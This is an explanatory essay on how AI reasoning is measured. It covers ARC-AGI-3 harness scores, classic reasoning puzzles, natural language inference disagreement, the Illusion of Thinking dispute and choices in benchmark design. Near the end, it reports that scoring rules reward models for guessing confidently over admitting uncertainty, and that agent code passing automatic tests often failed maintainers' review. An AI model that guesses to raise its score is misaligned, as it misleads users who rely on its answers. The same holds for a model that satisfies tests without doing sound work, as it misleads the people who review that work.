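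momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a post on an internet forum, calls the contrast between human and AI scores "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers picked a measure to get the result they wanted. The criticism of the contrast is fair, but the accusation seems too strong, because ARC Prize published its rule and the human data that anyone needs to check it. A more accurate headline would have been that the average tester scored somewhere around half and AI scored almost nothing, which was still a large gap.

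### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A *harness* is the software around a model in a test that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. At launch, the foundation allowed no special harness on its official leaderboard. Each model got the same short prompt and no tools, because scores from a harness made for these games would partly measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. In an experiment that supported this rule, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University, but on another game it scored 0 per cent with and without the harness.

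In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the official setup also deleted its models' private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the software dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting it off. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

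When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation tested it both ways. Its Standard harness has the same minimal interface for every company's models and lets a model carry forward whatever notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features to preserve the hidden reasoning between requests and to compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs on 55 games that the public can't see:

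| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The two best-known figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. When the effort setting was held constant, the adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Many news reports compared the 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

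The 62.7 per cent score measures how well Astra learns a game when it has to decide what to write down and loses the rest of its thinking. The foundation values this setup because it is the same for every company's models, and because the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions. The 99.9 per cent score measures how well Astra learns with the kind of memory that OpenAI trains its models to use and provides in its products.

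The adapter score seems better for comparing models with people. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to use the same procedure for humans and AI, and human players can remember what they were thinking one move earlier without having to rely on notes. The original objection to harnesses doesn't apply either, because keeping a model's reasoning is a general feature and contains no strategy for these games.

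The Standard harness is easier to justify for comparisons between companies, but the same interface can lower some models' scores more than others'. According to Faisal, OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the Standard harness and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8. With adapters they scored 100 and 97.5, which narrowed the gap from about 20 points to 2.5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the Standard harness with 81.2 per cent.

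The line between the model and the harness is also partly a convention. The official rules always let a company run its own tools behind its interface, where testers can't see them. The ARC-AGI-3 paper mentions that step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique outside the model and later became part of OpenAI's o1. If OpenAI had built its memory features into the model's interface, the official score might have been close to 99.9 per cent from the start. The foundation now publishes both scores with labels, so readers can choose the one that fits their question.

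The choice to count actions matters at least as much as the harness. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to keep their lead in efficiency for longer. People are still more efficient in dollars. Astra's run cost about $315 per game, while the foundation paid participants about $13 per attempt and another $5 for each game they solved. If people solve the hidden games as often as the public ones, a human solution costs about $35, a ninth as much. Defining intelligence as efficiency doesn't determine whether to count actions or dollars.

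### Why a full score would not prove AGI

OpenAI cited the 99.9 per cent when it announced the AGI era, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, disagreed. It had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when Astra nearly achieved one. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite goal, while much of what people learn to do has none of these. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

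This follows from the foundation's definition, under which AGI must be able to acquire any skill a human can. The 135 games cover a small part of that range. A very low score was good evidence that a system fell short, because most people who try the games make some progress. A full score removes that evidence but doesn't show that the system could learn to run a kitchen or comfort a child.

But ARC Prize has also made the criterion sound simpler, saying on its website that AGI will have arrived when an artificial system matches "the learning efficiency of humans". By ARC Prize's own measure of efficiency, Astra has done that on these games. The definition does not specify how many other kinds of task Astra would have to learn as efficiently, so that depends on a judgment about how much evidence is enough.

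The ARC-AGI series is meant to track the remaining gap between AI and people, so each new version focuses on what AI still does badly. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test the ability to come up with new ideas. A human baseline may be harder to set for this version, because ten members of the public might not come up with any new ideas in 20 minutes each.

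## Reasoning and the standard by which it is judged correct

Players of ARC-AGI-3 can see that a level is over when the next one appears, but in a test of reasoning, someone has to decide which conclusions follow from the information in the question. Different rules can lead to different conclusions from the same facts, so calling an answer "good reasoning" presupposes a standard, which psychologists call a *norm*. The usual candidates are logic, probability theory and success in practice. Psychologists have argued for decades about which norm suits people, and AI researchers have repeated much of that argument about machines.

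### The Wason selection task

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the classic example in 1966. Participants see four cards showing A, G, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to choose only the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other.

The standard answer is A and 7. A card breaks the rule only if it has an A on one side and a number other than 3 on the other, and only the A and 7 cards could turn out that way. The 3 card can't break the rule, because the rule allows other letters to have a 3 as well. About 10 per cent of participants find this answer, according to *Subtracting “ought” from “is”* (Elqayam and Evans, 2011). Most of the others choose A and 3, or A alone.

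Wason concluded that people are illogical. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater think participants are instead looking for the most informative cards. Suppose the cards come from a large pack in which 10 per cent have an A and 20 per cent have a 3, and a participant thinks it equally likely that the rule holds and that the letters and numbers are unrelated. If the rule holds, half of the 3s have an A on the back, compared with a tenth if it doesn't, so turning over a 3 provides evidence. An A on the back of a 7 would disprove the rule, but few 7s would have one. The table measures information in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

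| Card | Expected information | Could it disprove the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 bits | Yes |
| 3 | 0.15 bits | No |
| 7 | 0.05 bits | Yes |
| G | 0.01 bits | No |

By this measure, the best two cards are A and 3, which is the common "mistake". But if the rule is only about the four cards on the table, turning over A and 7 shows for certain whether it is true, and logic seems the better norm. How participants understood the question is a matter of fact, but someone still has to choose whether to mark them by that understanding or by the one Wason intended.

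People do much better when the rule is a familiar social one. When asked to enforce the rule that beer drinkers must be over 18, most people check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, and not the 25-year-old or the cola drinker. The logical form is the same, though the task has changed a little, from testing whether a rule is true to catching people who break it.

### The Linda problem

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an even better-known puzzle in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked students whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second.

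Judging Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller breaks a basic rule of probability, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If five in 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and four of those are feminists, the chance that she is a bank teller is 5 per cent and the chance that she is a feminist bank teller is 4 per cent.

Perhaps the students took "bank teller", next to the other option, to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. In that case they were comparing 1 per cent with 4 per cent, and the common answer is right. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by adding that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, and more than half of the participants still made the error. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that "probable" can also mean plausible in ordinary English, and that some statisticians don't apply probability to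 single cases. When researchers ask how many of 100 such women are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers, far fewer people make the error. In an experiment by Klaus Fiedler in 1988, about a fifth did.

This shows that wording matters a great deal, but it doesn't fully excuse the students, because it also suggests that people accept the rule they broke. The Linda problem is a better candidate for a real error than the card task, because Oaksford and Chater offer a rival norm for choosing cards. Gigerenzer's first point and the "isn't a feminist" reading both change the question, and neither includes a rival theory in which two things together are more probable than one of them alone.

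### The dispute over human rationality

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment could show ordinary people to be incompetent reasoners. He thought norms of reasoning came from ordinary people's considered intuitions about particular arguments. A psychologist's account of how people are able to reason rests on the same intuitions, so it can't conflict with the norms. On this view, wrong answers are slips or signs of missing education, much like the grammatical mistakes fluent speakers sometimes make. But many people believe a coin that has landed heads five times is due to land tails, and still believe it after thinking it over, so Cohen's method seems to turn their belief into a norm.

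Kahneman and Tversky kept probability theory as the standard and accepted that people often fall short of it. Gigerenzer prefers to judge thinking by how well it works in its environment, where simple rules of thumb can beat formal calculation. For example, someone asked which of two foreign cities is larger will often be right if they pick the one they have heard of.

Keith Stanovich found that participants with more cognitive ability give the standard answer more often on several of the disputed tasks, and in his earlier work he took this as evidence that the standard norm was the right one for those tasks. But tests of cognitive ability also depend on someone's judgment of which answers are correct, and able students may agree with the experimenters partly because they have had more of the schooling the experimenters had.

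Elqayam and Evans see a common flaw in Stanovich's argument and in Oaksford and Chater's: both use facts about how people think to support a claim about how they ought to think. They summarise Oaksford and Chater's case as follows:

1. People behave roughly as Bayesian probability recommends.
2. This behaviour is successful.
3. Therefore Bayesian probability is the right norm.

The conclusion needs a further premise, that reasoning ought to aim at this kind of success, and no experiment supplies it.

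Elqayam and Evans recommend that psychologists describe how people think instead of grading it, as linguists do with speech. Linguists record that double negatives such as "I don't know nothing" belong to the grammar of African American Vernacular English, even though schoolteachers call them bad English. Elqayam and Evans argue that grading also distorts research by leading psychologists to prefer new puzzles and untrained participants. It also leads them to treat an answer that meets the standard as evidence of analytical thinking, when people can reach that answer in other ways.

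The best reply, from the commentary *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011), published with the article, is that reasoning is a competence and competence is a normative concept. If a calculator shows 5 for 2 + 2, we can describe the output without judging it, but we need arithmetic as a standard to call the calculator faulty. Similarly, we need a norm that reasoning errors violate in order to study them or teach people to avoid them. Another commentary, *A role for normativism* (2011), argues more modestly that only some questions about thinking need norms.

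Elqayam and Evans use "competence" in the linguist Noam Chomsky's sense, for the structure of what a speaker knows, which they consider largely free of values. The reply that an error is always an error by some standard still seems right, but using a standard doesn't require endorsing it. In Nagel's terms, a psychologist who reports that 90 per cent of participants departed from classical logic is only characterizing their answers. To say that they reasoned badly is to appraise those answers, which needs a further argument.

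### Whether the rules of logic are value judgments

Elqayam and Evans distinguish three uses of "ought" and similar words. "Poverty should not exist" is an evaluation. "You must take the second exit" is a direction for someone who wants to reach a destination. "Ron should be able to catch the 4:25" is a prediction.

Logic mostly involves the second use. An argument is valid if its conclusion can't be false when its premises are true, and whether a given argument is valid in a given logic is a mathematical fact. Anyone who wants to avoid false conclusions therefore has a reason to use valid steps, and almost everyone who sets or takes a reasoning test wants to avoid them. So marking an invalid step as invalid is not a value judgment in any sense that should worry a reader of test scores. By contrast, the answer key for the item on Wechsler's test that gave credit for not hitting back relied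 on a view about how children should behave.

Choosing neutrally among norms is harder. The argument "The path is icy, so if it snows, the path will be icy" is valid in classical logic, where an "if" statement is true whenever its second half is true, but invalid on probabilistic accounts of "if". Most participants who reject it are therefore wrong by classical logic but right by the probabilistic accounts. The dispute is partly factual, because it concerns what English speakers mean by "if".

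Values matter more when avoiding error conflicts with reaching a conclusion. A detective who accepts only what follows with certainty from the evidence will never name a suspect. Logic cannot determine how much risk of error to accept, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do and to whom.

### What follows from a sentence

AI researchers ran into the same problem with *natural language inference* (NLI), a type of test in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Suppose the first is "A man with a guitar walks onto a stage" and the second is "A musician is about to perform." Many readers would say the second follows, but a strict logician would disagree because the man could be a stagehand. Dataset makers usually ask several people, called annotators, and store a single answer as the correct one.

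In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski examined whether annotators who disagreed were simply careless. They took sentence pairs from five popular datasets and had 50 annotators rate on a scale how strongly one sentence supported the other. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports that they collected about 19,840 ratings and that the disagreements were reproducible. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports that the ratings formed a substantial second cluster in about 20 per cent of the examples Pavlick and Kwiatkowski inspected. Carelessness would be more likely to scatter the ratings than to produce two clusters.

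An answer key that records only the majority's answer leaves out the minority view. If 60 per cent of annotators say that the guitar sentence supports the other and 40 per cent say it doesn't, a model that reasons like the minority gets no credit for such items, even if it reasons consistently.

Some disagreements between annotators deserve less respect than others. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* attributes its annotators' disagreements to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario, which makes them closer to mistakes than to rival interpretations. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes rewriting an ambiguous sentence as several clear ones and judging each separately. That would help when annotators have understood a sentence differently, but not in the guitar example, where annotators all understand the sentence in the same way and differ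 only about how much certainty "follows" requires.

A model can also be accurate by one standard because it fails another. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave people and language models three kinds of task: simple inferences, syllogisms and versions of Wason's card task. In a syllogism, two premises lead to a conclusion, as in "All judges are lawyers; some lawyers are rich; therefore some judges are rich." This example is invalid because there might be no judges among the rich lawyers, but its conclusion is easy to believe. The believability of a conclusion affected whether people and models judged an argument valid, and both did better on realistic versions of the card task.

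Those models are four years old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones. But a psychologist looking for a model of human thought would count the result as a success, while an engineer building a program to check contracts would count it as a defect.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple started the best-known dispute about machine reasoning. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They worried that models had already seen the usual mathematics problems in training, so they used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust:

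- *Tower of Hanoi*: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 and 8 take 255.
- *Checker Jumping*: swap red and blue pieces on a single row by sliding and jumping.
- *River Crossing*: ferry actors and their agents across a river, without leaving any actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
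- *Blocks World*: rearrange stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models released in early 2025, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, using a simulator to check every move. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point they also began to write shorter chains of thought, though they had plenty of room for longer ones. Even when the researchers supplied the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general reasoning abilities.

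*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, made three objections. First, long solutions could exceed the models' output limits. Second, River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so some models had received zero on unsolvable puzzles. Third, several models wrote a correct program when Lawsen asked for a short one to print the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of the moves themselves, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

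The objection about River Crossing was right. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs and pointed out that models mostly failed from three pairs on, even though the three-pair version takes only 11 moves. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on only solvable versions of the puzzle. The model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

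The objection about output limits was weaker. By Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens (pieces of text) per move, the 64,000-token limit left room for 12 disks, but most models failed before 9. Lawsen suggested that the models stopped early to save space, but that would not explain wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with 8 disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for just a few moves at a time, which mostly removed the length constraint, it still failed at around 8 disks.

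### Whether long puzzles test reasoning

A sudden collapse in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model has stopped reasoning. If a model has a 99 per cent chance of getting each move right, it will solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 5 disks in 73 per cent of attempts, with 8 disks in 8 per cent, and with 10 disks almost never. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found that this simple formula fits real models poorly because their errors are not independent. They propose that errors occur when small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text build up past a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers and matched most of the results from about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, but it failed completely on one task.

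This explanation is plausible, and it makes the failures look more like slips than ignorance of the method. A pupil who knows long multiplication will also make mistakes with 40-digit numbers. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with 10, which a steady rate of slips doesn't obviously explain. *LEAD* (2026) uses a more informative test. Models receive the solution method and must write both the next move and the resulting position, so researchers can tell a wrong choice from a correct choice carried out wrongly.

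Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues then solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system gives each move to a fresh model call, discards answers that appear unreliable, and takes votes until one answer leads by a set number. If a single call is right 99 per cent of the time and the only alternative is one wrong answer, a four-vote lead reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in 96 million. The system would then complete all 1,048,575 moves without an error about 99 per cent of the time. Small, non-reasoning models were enough.

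Whether models in 2025 could "solve" the puzzle therefore depends on what counts as a solution:

| Standard | Result on Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|
| One model writes out every move | Fails from around 8 disks |
| One model writes a program that prints the moves | Succeeds with 15 disks, in a few trials |
| Many model calls, checked by voting, produce every move | Succeeds with 20 disks |

The two sides agree on most of these facts but disagree about which row tests reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues barred tools on purpose, and compared the models to a student who must integrate by hand in an exam, although software could do it instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. Lawsen thinks that writing the program shows understanding, and that listing the moves tests only "typing".

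The exam comparison supports Shojaee and colleagues less than it seems to. Teachers who ban software usually give marks for method, and a student who explained the Tower of Hanoi method correctly but slipped at move 40 would get most of the marks. Shojaee and colleagues also didn't test people on the puzzles, and few people could list 255 moves without a mistake. But the Tower of Hanoi method is in many programming textbooks, so a correct program may show memory more than understanding. As with Otto and his notebook, whether to allow tools depends on what the score is for.

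Models newer than those of 2025 still scored higher with tools than without them. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested leading models on long chains of circuit problems. At the greater depths, they got about 1 per cent right without tools, while a model that could write and run code got 44 out of 50 right.

### Mathematics in late 2026

The collapse at 8 disks is a poor guide to what models can now do in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September, and that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster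 announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof.

The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day against four criteria: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Several independent programs checked the proof's validity. By the standard of valid steps, the proof has passed a stricter test than most mathematics written by people. Human experts still had to judge the first criterion, because a proof checker can't determine whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

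The proof is harder to score by the standard of independence. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine article reporting that Claude worked for months under an expert's guidance, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. A judge who allowed no help would have to give the OpenAI results more credit for reasoning, even though the Riemann hypothesis was the more famous problem.

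Mathematicians also expect a proof to explain why a theorem is true. Torres points out that the checks establish the result without explaining it, and Alpöge released no version for human readers because written versions were more than 250,000 pages long. So a mathematician can be certain that the proof is correct and still think it falls short of what a proof should be.

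## Choices made in building an AI benchmark

Lean can certify a proof because mathematicians agree on what a valid step is. People agree much less about what it takes to understand a language or write good software, so anyone who builds a benchmark for these abilities has to decide what counts as success. The decisions begin with which tasks to include and end with a *leaderboard*, a public ranking of models by score.

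### Tasks that stand for "language understanding"

GLUE, a 2018 benchmark, combined nine English-language tasks into one score. By July 2019 the best model scored 88.4, compared with 87.1 for people. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with eight harder tasks to measure progress towards "general-purpose language understanding". In one task, a model reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and has to say whether this happened because the sun was rising or because the grass was cut.

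Wang and colleagues invited other researchers to suggest tasks, received about 30 proposals and applied six criteria. One required a task to test whether a system can understand and reason about English texts. The others were practical. The task had to be hard for current systems but doable for most college-educated English speakers, and a program had to be able to grade the answers. Training data had to be public already, with a licence that allowed reuse. They preferred tasks with simple formats.

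In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that no dataset can measure general ability, and that benchmarks should stick to specific tasks in a known context. They called the tasks in supposedly general benchmarks "samples of convenience", because nobody had derived them from a theory of what understanding a language involves. They criticized GLUE, for example, for ignoring what speakers imply without saying it.

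A limited sample can sometimes support a general claim. For example, a poll of 1,000 people can represent a whole country if pollsters draw names at random from a list of voters. But there is no list of all the things people do with language, and anyone who wrote one would have to decide whether comforting a friend is one entry or fifty. A licence requirement helped determine which skills went into a score that readers took to be about language in general, even though the requirement wasn't based on a view about language.

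Wang and colleagues gave the eight tasks equal weights because they lacked "a fair criterion" for any other scheme. An equally weighted average counts a one-point gain the same on every task. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who objects to such averages because 80 per cent accuracy may be enough for a botanist identifying irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want at least 99 per cent.

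*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced HELM, first maps out the situations in which people might use a language model and the qualities they might want from it, then selects 16 core scenarios and seven kinds of measure from that map. The paper is open about choosing tasks for their social importance, and readers can use the map to see what was left out. Someone who thinks the selection neglects farmers can point to the gap, whereas a critic of SuperGLUE has to work out what the full range of tasks would have been.

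### Whose law, history and geography

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test from 2020, covers 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, computer science and law. Its makers compiled it from English-language sources, and developers often use machine translations of it to show how well a model performs in other languages.

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 people label a sample of 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject. At least three people labelled each question, and the majority label was used. The researchers found that 28 per cent of the questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. Of the questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9 per cent were about North America or Europe. Most of the questions about Western culture were about the United States. In the humanities, 68 per cent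 of questions were culture-specific, while the share in science and mathematics was very small.

The Swahili version of MMLU includes questions about American law. A model could produce perfect Swahili, answer questions about Kenyan law well and still score poorly. This makes the test misleading for a firm in Nairobi, though it might be useful to an American firm with Swahili-speaking clients.

In Moral Scenarios, one of MMLU's subjects, models have to judge actions by "moral standards in the US". The instruction specifies the country whose standards apply, unlike Wechsler's item about not hitting back. Whether most Americans consider an action wrong is a factual question, although choosing to ask about Americans is a value judgment.

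The culture-specific questions also affect how models rank. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the whole sample and on each part of it. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, they counted an average across languages of 5.7 changes of rank on the culture-specific questions and 3.4 on the others. Some of this difference is probably unrelated to culture, because the other questions make up 72 per cent of the sample and a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall ranking more closely.

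Singh and colleagues released a version in 42 languages and recommended reporting scores for the two groups of questions separately. Professional translators or volunteers checked many of the translations, and the corrections are an improvement by anyone's standards. Separate scores let readers decide how much American knowledge matters to them, but don't add questions about Kenyan law.

### Questions that models have already failed

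When every leading model gets 95 per cent on a test, the test no longer shows which is best. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions in dozens of fields. Its makers tried candidate questions on leading models and kept the ones the models failed. In mid-2025 every published score was still below 30 per cent.

Removing questions that existing models can already answer changes what a benchmark score means. Suppose models X and Y each answer 700 out of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and 600 of those are the same questions. If the benchmark's makers filter with X, they keep the 300 questions that X got wrong. X then scores zero on the finished test and Y scores 33 per cent, although they did equally well on the original 1,000. Makers can reduce this problem by filtering with several models, but a low score will still partly reflect how they chose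 the questions. A rise from 10 to 40 per cent on a filtered test also doesn't mean that a model knows four times as much as before.

Filtering also increases the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose the key is wrong for 50 of the 1,000 questions, and the models answer 90 per cent of the other 950 correctly. The filter then keeps 95 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5 per cent to about a third. Experts can find and remove them, but they have to look much harder than they would with an unfiltered test.

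Building a test around what models can't do is reasonable if the aim is to follow progress at the frontier. But a hospital choosing a model wants to know how often it will answer staff questions correctly, and such a test would probably exclude most of those questions.

### The cost of a wrong answer

Language models sometimes make confident false statements, called *hallucinations*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks encourage them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

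SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much this matters. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that gives as many correct answers and as few incorrect ones as possible, but these two goals can conflict. The percentages of right, wrong and missing answers below come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), and the last three rows are calculated from them.

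| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty for wrong answers | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 points | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini is slightly better on accuracy alone. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, gpt-5-thinking-mini is far ahead. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order.

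The size of the penalty states how bad an error is compared with saying nothing. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right and a wrong answer costs *L* points. Answering then earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so answering pays only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent sure. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75 per cent, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90 per cent. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75 per cent as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

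How heavily a benchmark should penalize wrong answers is a value judgment that no fact about the models determines. In a pub quiz, a wrong answer does no more harm than a blank, so the penalty should be zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) calls the usefulness of a response "context specific and subjective". It points out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the number of people a lift can carry.

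Some leaderboards have already adopted a penalty for wrong answers. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and subtracted the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 36 per cent right. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 39 per cent right but about 49 per cent wrong. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined to answer every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. It follows from setting the penalty at 1, which treats a model that is wrong more often than right as worse than no model at all.

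A model's score on SimpleQA also depends on whether the prompt states the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues retested GPT-5-mini and o4-mini in 2026. Without instructions about scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and o4-mini 20.6. When the prompt stated that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8 per cent and o4-mini stayed at about 20. GPT-5-mini's lower initial score apparently reflected greater caution rather than less knowledge. Stating the rule separates the two, which makes the result easier to interpret whatever penalty for wrong answers the reader prefers.

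There is also a case for leaving the rule out. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering a question. A good assistant has to work out for itself that a question about a lift calls for more caution than one about an acronym, and a test that always states the penalty can't measure that skill.

### Answers that a program can check

The eight tasks in SuperGLUE all had to have answers that a program could grade in line with human judgment. Wang and colleagues rejected some text-writing tasks because the automatic measures for them were too poor. Most benchmark makers have the same preference. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, found that 81.3 per cent relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program compares the response with a stored answer. Thirteen per cent used human ratings.

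Benchmark builders have good reasons to prefer automatic grading. It is cheap and gives the same answer the same mark every time. Raji and colleagues report that researchers in speech recognition and machine translation evaluated their systems about twice a year until the 1980s, when they adopted shared tests with automatic scoring and could evaluate them every hour. The tests also made it harder to win support for an impressive theory without results.

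The disadvantage of automatic grading is that it tends to leave out abilities that have no answer key. A program can easily check the date of a battle, but not whether an essay about the battle is fair. The total score then counts dates and leaves out fairness, even if the benchmark's makers don't think dates matter more.

Even in software, where a program can test whether other programs work, a benchmark's creators have to choose what counts as a good solution. SWE-bench, one of the most influential coding benchmarks, consists of 2,294 problems from real projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A model solves a problem if its code passes a set of automatic tests. Before accepting new code, the people who maintain such projects also want it to be readable, documented and easy to change later.

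METR, a nonprofit best known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete, has studied whether AI-written code that passes automatic tests is also good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. In 2025 it gave an AI agent 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the tests on more than a third of them, but none of it was ready to accept, because of problems such as missing tests and poor code quality. In a larger comparison published in 2026, maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions they reviewed, all of which had passed the tests. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

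If a maintainer finds a bug that the tests missed, the tests were faulty, and everyone has a reason to improve them. But a maintainer might also reject working code because it would be hard to change in five years, while a start-up that plans to throw the program away next month might happily accept it. The maintainer is then using a different standard of good software from the one built into the tests, and adding more tests of whether the code runs won't resolve that difference.

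### How a benchmark steers research

Some organisations set up benchmarks to attract researchers to a problem they have an obvious interest in solving. The US government's standards institute spent more than $6.5 million on a face recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998, because the Department of Defense wanted the technology. Netflix offered a prize for better film recommendations.

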